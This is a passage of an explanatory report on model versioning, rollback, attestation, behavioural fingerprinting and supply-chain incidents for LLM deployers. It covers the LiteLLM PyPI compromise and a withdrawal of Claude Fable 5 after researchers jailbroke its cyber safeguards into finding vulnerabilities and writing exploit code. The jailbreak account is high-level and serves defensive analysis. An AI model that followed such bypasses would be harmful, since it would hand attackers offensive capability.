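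One rater scored nine providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked every score to a quoted passage. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so agreement between raters is unknown. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The mean was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The answers most relevant to a rollback were:

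| Practice | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Puts dates or version numbers in model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders link a response to the evaluation of the version served | 0 |

All nine providers use names that look like fixed versions, but only five document that customers can rely on those versions to stay fixed. The GPT-5 safety report gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor can't tell from the report which dated snapshot produced the results.

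The zero in the last row reflects a strict test. Anthropic came closest to passing because it states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name. But a customer has only Anthropic's word that the system answering today is the one in the report. Abraham and Bucknall measured what outsiders can verify, so a low score is not evidence that a provider has misled anyone.

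The researchers also assessed seven hosts against four criteria. Fireworks AI met two and the others met three. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. It served gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same model. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. A clinic whose gateway switches to another host during a fault may therefore get different answers from a model with the same name.

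Replicate, another host, had the best identifiers. It labels each deployment with a *hash*, a short code computed from the content itself, so any change to the content produces a different code. It also keeps older versions available, so a customer can record the hash of the version it tested and request that version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash. For a downloaded model, a hash identifies the exact file, but not which other models it came from.

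### Hardware attestation

*Attestation* would let a customer check which software was answering without seeing the weights. The provider runs the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The environment also signs each answer, which ties the answer to the software identified by the hash.

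Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the check has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the GPUs each produce a signed report, and the GPUs release their encryption keys only after the reports pass. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of encrypting data between processor and GPU at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

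If the provider said it had rolled model A back to Friday's version, the clinic would at present have to take its word. With attestation, the clinic could confirm the rollback by comparing the new report with the one it had saved on Friday.

The customer still has to trust several parties. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence is only as reliable as the hardware's design, the manufacturer's signing system and the list of approved versions. Keeping that list up to date could be a lot of work if the 223 labels for "gpt-4.1" indicate how many configurations a provider runs. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must set up the environment honestly, and that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A router or filter outside the environment could also change without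 altering the report.

A valid report also doesn't mean that the software is sound. Anthropic deliberately deployed the code that exposed its compiler bug in August 2025, so that code would have had a valid report even though it dropped the most likely word. But customers would still have seen that something had changed and when, which might have shortened the search for the cause.

The main obstacle is that providers have to offer attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found the hardware for it in commercial use but no sign of attested answers in the model APIs of Google, Amazon, Anthropic or OpenAI. It estimates that providers could offer them within two to three years if a regulator required it.

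### Behavioural fingerprinting

A customer can also look for changes without the provider's help by using *behavioural fingerprinting*. This involves sending a set of test prompts, storing a summary of the answers, and later repeating the prompts to see whether the answers have changed. The fingerprint comes from the model's behaviour, unlike OpenAI's code, which was a label the provider attached.

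Telling different models apart is fairly easy. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method called LLMmap that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight prompts. Finding a small change within one model is harder, because even an unchanged model's answers vary between requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that uses the probabilities some APIs return with each token, so it works only with those APIs. A small change to the model can shift these probabilities even when the words stay the same, and the method detected changes as slight as a single step of fine-tuning. Other methods have tended to cost too much for continuous use, which is why outsiders leave most APIs unmonitored.

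*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) explains that every such method has to balance false alarms against missed changes. A harmless move to new chips may set off a very sensitive test, while a less sensitive one may miss a fault that affects only questions about medicines. The clinic also needs a baseline from before the fault, which it can't collect after the provider has replaced the model.

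The customer can run the test without the provider's cooperation, but has to assume that the provider isn't trying to cheat. A provider that recognises the prompts can tune a new version to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using some public prompts, so that others can repeat the test, and some secret ones that change over time. If only the secret prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

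Contracts can also restrict benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either prohibited it or had broad rules against competing uses that might cover it. The clinic is unlikely to count as a competitor, but a company that monitored many providers and sold the results might.

### The case against pinning

Pinning would have protected the clinic from Monday's faulty version of model A. But if Friday's version had the fault and Monday's corrected it, pinning would have kept the clinic on the faulty version. If the clinic then did nothing until the provider retired it with six months' notice, the faulty version would answer about 90,000 more messages.

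Security repairs raise the same problem. Providers sometimes change a model because people have found new *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round its safety training. Customers on an alias receive the repair automatically, as DeepSeek's customers did with V3.1-Terminus. Under Anthropic's rules, a model with repaired weights gets a new name, so customers pinned to the old version have to choose to switch.

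Providers can still protect customers who have pinned an old model version by updating the filters around it. This is a good reason to leave filters out of the promise of stability, even though each update may mean that claims customers have tested no longer apply. A clinic that wanted its whole configuration frozen would have to give up those updates too.

Pinning is therefore safest for customers who keep testing newer versions and move when one is better. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both models and comparing the answers before switching. The clinic could do this with its 200 questions about missed tablets, then keep the old snapshot in its gateway as a fallback until it is retired. It would also need to know which updates were urgent, but only two of the nine providers on the scorecard flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

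## A withdrawn model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A customer who has pinned a model can still lose it suddenly if a government restricts it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later because of a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July with an extra filter. Every host lost the model at once, so to keep working, customers had to switch to a different model, which might fail at tasks that Fable 5 had done well.

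### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safety classifiers to block requests and answers that might help someone carry out a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, under an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing.

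Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to export either model or to give foreign nationals inside the United States access to it. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

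The companies that resold Fable 5 had to withdraw it too. Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended the model in Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) uses the word "recalling", but this was a withdrawal that took only hours because customers held no copies of the model.

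Restoring the models took longer than withdrawing them. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because Anthropic knew exactly who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products the next day and said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

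Some customers could not go back to using Fable 5 exactly as they had before. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer tried three ways of reaching the model through Amazon on 1 July. One worked, one returned errors, and the third returned a message that the model did not exist. Amazon now listed Fable 5 in five regions instead of two, but no longer in Stockholm, one of the original two.

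### A new filter instead of a rollback

Anthropic had no earlier public version of Fable to restore, and it did not change the model's weights. To correct the problem, it trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead.

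If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times against a 99% block rate would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic replies that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which should catch people who keep trying.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes sense if its purpose is to keep attackers away from the skills that only the stronger model has. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, but its answers give attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

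The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only the harmless requests in that margin. A wider margin gives more protection but causes more refusals. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells developers to write software that treats refusals from Fable 5 as a normal response.

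Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and that a filter for one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones. Anthropic expects people to find more techniques and has invited security researchers to report them.

The filter also could not affect answers that Fable 5 had given between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic was better able than most providers to review those answers, because it keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. It could have searched them for earlier uses of the technique, but it did not report such a search in either of its statements.

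### Was the order proportionate?

Anthropic complied with the order but argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that holding every company to this standard would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Its main evidence came from tests on weaker models, which showed that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

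These tests show that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but not what else the technique might have extracted from Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic denies this, and says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is better supported because Fox Business offers no evidence for its claim, though Anthropic had the most to gain from its own account.

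The government also objected to how Anthropic had responded. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and another told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness". A person close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the aim, the seriousness of this particular jailbreak mattered less.

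Outsiders disagreed too. Fortune (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "cartoonish". Others told the magazine that Anthropic had brought it on itself by warning the public how dangerous Mythos was. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making policy through private letters to companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. (In the EU, the AI Act sets out when regulators can have a model withdrawn.)

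Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
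- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which assessors may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is automatically rated level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been rated high, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

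If Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would probably also be at level 0. A sceptic could object that the score depends on what testers extracted, and so may underrate a technique that nobody has fully explored. The draft also leaves open the question that divided the two sides in June, because Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but these could be anything from a new filter to a full withdrawal.

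### How GitLab switches to another host

Deployers had no say in any of this and had to keep their products running. GitLab, a platform where programmers store and develop code, has published the emergency procedure it uses when a host fails. GitLab's *AI Gateway* explains that a configuration file tells the company's gateway which model to use for each feature. The file is part of the software that GitLab installs on its servers, so changing it normally takes a code change and 30 to 60 minutes of deployment. For emergencies, GitLab added a setting that overrides the file. Engineers store this setting in Vault, a secure system for passwords and other secrets, and use it in three steps:

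1. An engineer opens Vault and enters a replacement for each affected feature. In GitLab's example, chat and code generation move to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock because Google's Vertex AI has failed. If a feature already lists several hosts, the engineer can enter all of them except the faulty one. Any feature left out of the setting keeps its usual model. The engineer also files a change request, so that there is a record.
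2. The engineer turns on fast deployment, finds the most recent deployment pipeline (the automated sequence that installs the software) and reruns its last job. The gateway then picks up the new setting.
3. Once the host has recovered, the engineer turns off fast deployment and deletes the entries added in step 1, leaving any that were there before. The next routine deployment restores the usual hosts.

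The failover takes about two to five minutes. GitLab warns engineers to check that they are rerunning the latest pipeline, because an older one would roll back the software and might remove recent security fixes. Engineers also need access to Vault, so anyone who might be on duty during an outage should request it from IT beforehand. The procedure also assumes that the gateway is sound, which was not true for some users of the gateway library LiteLLM in March 2026.

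In GitLab's example, the model stays the same and only the host changes. This works when the fault lies with the host. On 29 July 2026, for instance, a fault at a company supplying Fable 5 to GitHub caused an outage of about two hours, during which up to 21% of requests to the model in GitHub Copilot failed. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) says GitHub is adding redundant endpoints so that it can reach the model another way next time.

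Switching to another host did not help in June, because no host was allowed to serve Fable 5. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), reports that users who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat tool got an error. Engineers fixed this by removing Fable 5 from the service, and users had to choose another model by hand.

GitLab has a separate and much slower procedure for changing the model behind a feature. Under its *Model Migration Process*, the teams responsible for each feature adjust their prompts, test the new model and release it gradually. For the move from Claude 3.7 planned in May 2025, Claude 4 had to score at least as well as the older model on 200 examples from a coding benchmark, have an equal or lower rate of failing to produce an answer, and make a good impression on GitLab's staff during a week of use.

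The law firm Greenberg Traurig gave customers similar advice during the suspension in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It told them to search their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to the suspended models, and to check whether their contracts, internal policies or industry regulations required them to validate another model before moving work to it.

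### Why a better average can hide new failures

GitLab's first condition in 2025 compared two average scores. A new model can meet such a condition and still fail at many tasks that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call each of these cases a *negative flip*, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines as an instance that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The *regression rate* is the share of all test tasks that flip in this way:

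regression rate = tasks that went from right to wrong ÷ all tasks tested

The *improvement rate* is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in the average score equals the improvement rate minus the regression rate, so the average alone doesn't show either rate.

Suppose a government order takes model A offline, and the clinic wants to send A's half of its messages to model B. It has 200 test messages with known correct answers and has tried both models on them:

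| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 158 | 12 | 170 |
| A wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Model B answers 88% of the test messages correctly, compared with 85% for A, but it fails on 12 that A answered correctly, a regression rate of 6%. If the test messages are typical of the 500 that A handled each day, B will make about 60 mistakes a day where A made 75, and about 30 of those 60 will be new. Staff may have learned which kinds of message to double-check when A answered them, but they would not know to look for B's new mistakes. If the 12 regressions include all the questions about missed tablets, the clinic should not switch, even though B is more accurate overall.

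### Measurements from recent upgrades

The clinic's table records each answer as right or wrong, but a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore put 900 questions to each of three successive OpenAI models, asking each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably regressed only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. They defined reliable improvement the same way.

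| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Improved | Regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

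Every upgrade made the answers to some questions reliably worse, even where the average rose. The rates are probably higher than a typical business would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often right only some of the time. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly has less room to change.

Xu and Wu's data also show that a single run identifies regressions poorly. When they picked one answer per question from each model at random, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and another 115 reliable regressions did not show up in that run. The clinic would therefore need to repeat its 200 messages many times before trusting the count of 12.

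Some regressions affect only the form of an answer. The official scoring program for the instruction-following test has a strict mode and a loose mode that ignores small formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 in strict mode but only 0.04 points lower in loose mode. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but the clinic's booking software could reject an answer in an unexpected format.

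Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, saw similar problems when they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between models. Tasks that called for JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data, broke more often. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its answers in extra information. They ran each prompt only three to five times, too few to estimate a regression rate. They recommend setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, so that good results on one cannot make up for failures on another. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every JSON answer correctly and produce no security violations.

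Regressions can do more damage when a model takes actions. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes 711 simulated business tasks in which a model had to look up records, apply a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka, which sells AI evaluations, ran each task five times. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of AI agents, but its success rate on Toloka's tasks was 3.7 to 4.0 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the family, did 6.7 to 8.7 points worse. In two thirds of the clearest regressions, the new model either wrote a wrong value or took an extra action, such as creating a duplicate support ticket. A clinic's assistant that made the same kind of mistake might book a patient twice.

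Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so it cannot rule out that OpenAI changed something in its serving stack between the two rounds of testing. The drop is still large enough to give deployers reason to test their own workflows, since the public scores rose.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates to open-weight models, including Qwen and Llama, and found no warning sign that predicted regressions in all of them. Such a sign would let a deployer save work by testing only the tasks likely to regress. The old model's hardest questions did not account for all the regressions either, so the clinic cannot limit its tests to the messages that were difficult for model A.

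### How long a switch takes

The prompts need work as well as the tests. A deployer has usually tuned its prompts to the old model, so a new model may do badly at first for reasons that better wording would fix. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to compare candidate models fairly. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, repeats this until everything passes, and then checks that its current workload still runs properly. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks, while Fable 5's users had a few hours.

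Few developers seem to prepare, even with plenty of warning. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied public code changes that moved software away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late. This overstates how many products broke, because some developers had probably stopped using the old model earlier and were only tidying up their code. Longer notice seemed to help. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that had a year's notice.

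Kim also found that only 4.5% of developers' descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Developers whose software already used a gateway or similar layer were about as likely to be late as those without one. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the failure from its users. For example, one app for identifying dog breeds kept running after its model was gone and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

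## A compromised dependency: the LiteLLM releases of March 2026

A gateway lets a deployer switch models when one fails, but the gateway can also fail, and it usually holds the keys to every provider it connects to. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library, to steal such keys. The registry that distributed them blocked new downloads within hours, and a user could reinstall the previous version in minutes, but neither step disabled the keys the attackers had already copied.

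ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. Most users install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software.

### How the attackers got publishing rights

The attack began a month earlier with Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, attackers took an access token from Trivy's automated build system, according to Aqua Security, which makes Trivy. The Trivy team replaced its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens used to access other systems) on 1 March, but some of the old ones still worked. According to an advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, the replacement took a few days, and the attackers could have used a working token during that time to steal the new credentials. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy.

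LiteLLM's build process ran the Trivy scanner automatically. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), identifies three weaknesses in that process. It did not pin Trivy to a known version, it ran every step in one shared environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read those credentials and send them to the attackers.

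The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who reviewed that code before updating would have found nothing wrong.

### The events of 24 March

PyPI's *Incident Report* gives the intervals between the upload, the first report and the quarantine. Counting from the first upload at 10:39 UTC produces this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
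|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, which blocks new installations |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted both versions |
| 16:15 | The official advisory appears |

Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch reported the attack to PyPI. According to *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026), McMahon used Claude to help confirm that the file on PyPI was malicious, and Claude suggested the address to write to. PyPI received 13 reports from users in all.

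Accounts of the quarantine disagree. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* says 46. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, and its figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. Someone who installed LiteLLM at noon might wrongly conclude from the shorter figures that they had escaped. (LiteLLM's own list of people who may be affected covers installations up to 16:00.)

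PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. At its usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 installations in that time, so roughly 46% fetched a malicious version. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations take the newest version. The number of affected organisations must be far smaller than 119,000, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

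### How a product can receive a library nobody chose

A *direct dependency* is a package that a product's developers chose themselves. A *transitive dependency* is one that arrives because another package needs it.

Suppose the clinic had picked a different gateway and had never heard of LiteLLM. On the morning of 24 March, its programmer installs a toolkit for building AI agents, to try out automatic appointment reminders. The toolkit's requirements include "litellm>=1.0", meaning any version from 1.0 onwards, so the installer also installs the newest one, 1.82.8. The programmer typed only the toolkit's name, but the malicious code can now read every password on that computer.

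FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency at the time. It found that 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions, including 1,671 that it classes as unpinned. The other 283 had requirements that ruled those versions out. These figures understate the exposure because they exclude packages that depended on LiteLLM through another package, as the clinic's reminder program did.

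### Lockfiles, hashes and delayed updates

A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package in a product, including the transitive ones, and a hash of each file. The installer fetches those versions and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A clinic with a lockfile from 23 March would have kept version 1.82.6, or whatever older version it was using, no matter how often it rebuilt its server. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) was unaffected by the attack because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

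On 24 March, the version numbers in a lockfile would have been enough protection, since the attackers published new versions and left the old files alone. Hashes mattered more in the attack on Trivy, where the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on one component to malicious code. Projects that had pinned one of those labels, rather than the hash of a safe version, received that code.

Lockfiles have two gaps. If the clinic had updated its lockfile at noon on 24 March, the file would have recorded version 1.82.8 and its correct hash, and the installer would have accepted that version every time. A lockfile also protects only the product it belongs to. The toolkit's developers may have locked their own copy of LiteLLM, but the clinic's installer follows the looser requirement they published.

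Delaying updates would have closed both gaps here. PyPI recommends a *dependency cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Because PyPI quarantined the malicious versions in under three hours, even a one-day delay would have kept them out. As with pinned models, a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. A delay also protects users only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. PyPI works with researchers who scan new releases, but in this case a user noticed the problem.

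### Why returning to 1.82.6 was not enough

GitLab's advisory on the attack gives one solution, downgrading to version 1.82.6. This removes the malicious package, but the attackers keep whatever they have copied. A stolen key to model A works from any computer until model A's provider disables it, whichever version of LiteLLM the clinic is running.

The official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) reproduced in full in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also tells users to revoke and replace every credential that LiteLLM could have reached, and to isolate and examine the affected system. The malicious code installed a second program, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that fetched further instructions from the attackers and would keep running after LiteLLM was uninstalled.

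Many organisations seem not to have replaced all their stolen credentials. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). An organisation's presence in the archive means that its secrets were exposed, not that anyone used them. But TechRadar reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some of the keys still worked nearly five months after the theft, even though the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

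LiteLLM had checked version 1.82.6 against the source code and confirmed that it contained none of the attackers' code. But LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how they checked API keys, which could let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database. Users who went back to 1.82.6 and stayed there would have kept that flaw, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7.

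### Recovery at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's gateway does run on LiteLLM, and its server installed version 1.82.8 during a routine rebuild at 11:00 on 24 March. The clinic hears about the attack at 17:00. Official advice from March and October, combined with the lesson of Trivy's incomplete replacement, suggests this order:

1. *Isolate the server.* The clinic disconnects it from the network and keeps a copy of its disk for investigators. Failover can't help, because the gateway is what performs it, so staff have to answer patients' messages themselves.
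2. *Find every other copy.* Staff search build logs, container images and their own computers for both malicious versions. They should search the files directly, because version 1.82.8 runs its code whenever Python starts, and Python's own installer is a Python program.
3. *Revoke the old credentials from a clean computer.* These include the keys to models A and B, the passwords for the patient database and booking system, and the keys that staff use to log in to the server. The clinic starts with any account that can create new credentials, so that the attackers can't use it to obtain the replacements.
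4. *Build a new server.* Starting from nothing is safer than cleaning the old one, which may contain other programs that the attackers left behind. The clinic installs a verified version of LiteLLM from a lockfile with hashes.
5. *Issue new credentials* and put them only on the new server.
6. *Try the old credentials.* Each one should fail. Creating a new key does not always disable the old one, which may explain what Beaumont found.
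7. *Check how anyone used the old credentials* between 11:00 and the moment they stopped working. Unexpected charges for model A would suggest that a thief had been using it. If someone had opened the patient database, the clinic would have to tell the patients.
8. *Restore service*, first with test messages and then with real ones, and move to a repaired version of LiteLLM when one appears.

PyPI needed to act only once to stop new installations everywhere, but each affected organisation has to replace its credentials separately with every company that issued it a key. CircleCI, which runs automated builds for other businesses, could only urge its customers to replace theirs in its *Reminder*.

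### The second attack, in October

LiteLLM itself failed to revoke a key that it knew it had exposed. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), someone accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of the company's internal tools on 27 May. Staff quickly removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories. On 21 October, the attacker released a malicious version, 1.107.0.

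The safeguards LiteLLM had added since March did not stop this. The company now signed its container images so users could check where they came from, but its own build system made and signed the malicious release. The official container image, which had been safe in March, was malicious this time. It stayed available for almost an hour longer than the PyPI package, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove it.

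*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, someone was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon credentials. The clinic in the example heard about the March attack after six hours, so at that speed the thieves would have been using its keys before it began step 1.

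### What an inventory of components would add

An organisation cannot start any of the recovery steps until it knows it has the faulty package. Researchers at the security company Check Point warned in October that LiteLLM can be running where nobody deliberately installed it, because other AI platforms include it, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*.

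A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the packages in a product, including transitive dependencies, with their versions. An *AI bill of materials* also covers models and datasets. For the clinic, it would list the snapshot of model A, the exact open-weight model file and the data used to fine-tune it, alongside LiteLLM. Two open standards support such lists. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024).

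This knowledge proved useful in May 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that Mistral provides for using its models. LiteLLM connects to those models, so its users had reason to worry. But LiteLLM knew that its software contacted Mistral's API directly and never installed the package, so it could tell users that they didn't need to do anything.

LiteLLM needed only reliable knowledge of its own dependencies for that, not an AI bill of materials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) offered users scripts that searched their build logs for the two malicious versions, which suggests that in March LiteLLM could not count on its users to know even their own dependencies. This is weak evidence about how many organisations keep inventories.

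An inventory also has to record what each build installed. If the clinic had made its list on 25 March, after returning to version 1.82.6, the list would have shown a safe version and no sign of the previous day's theft. The clinic would need a dated list for every build and a separate record of which credentials each machine could read, since component lists don't normally include credentials.

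## Withdrawing open weights: Stable Diffusion 1.5

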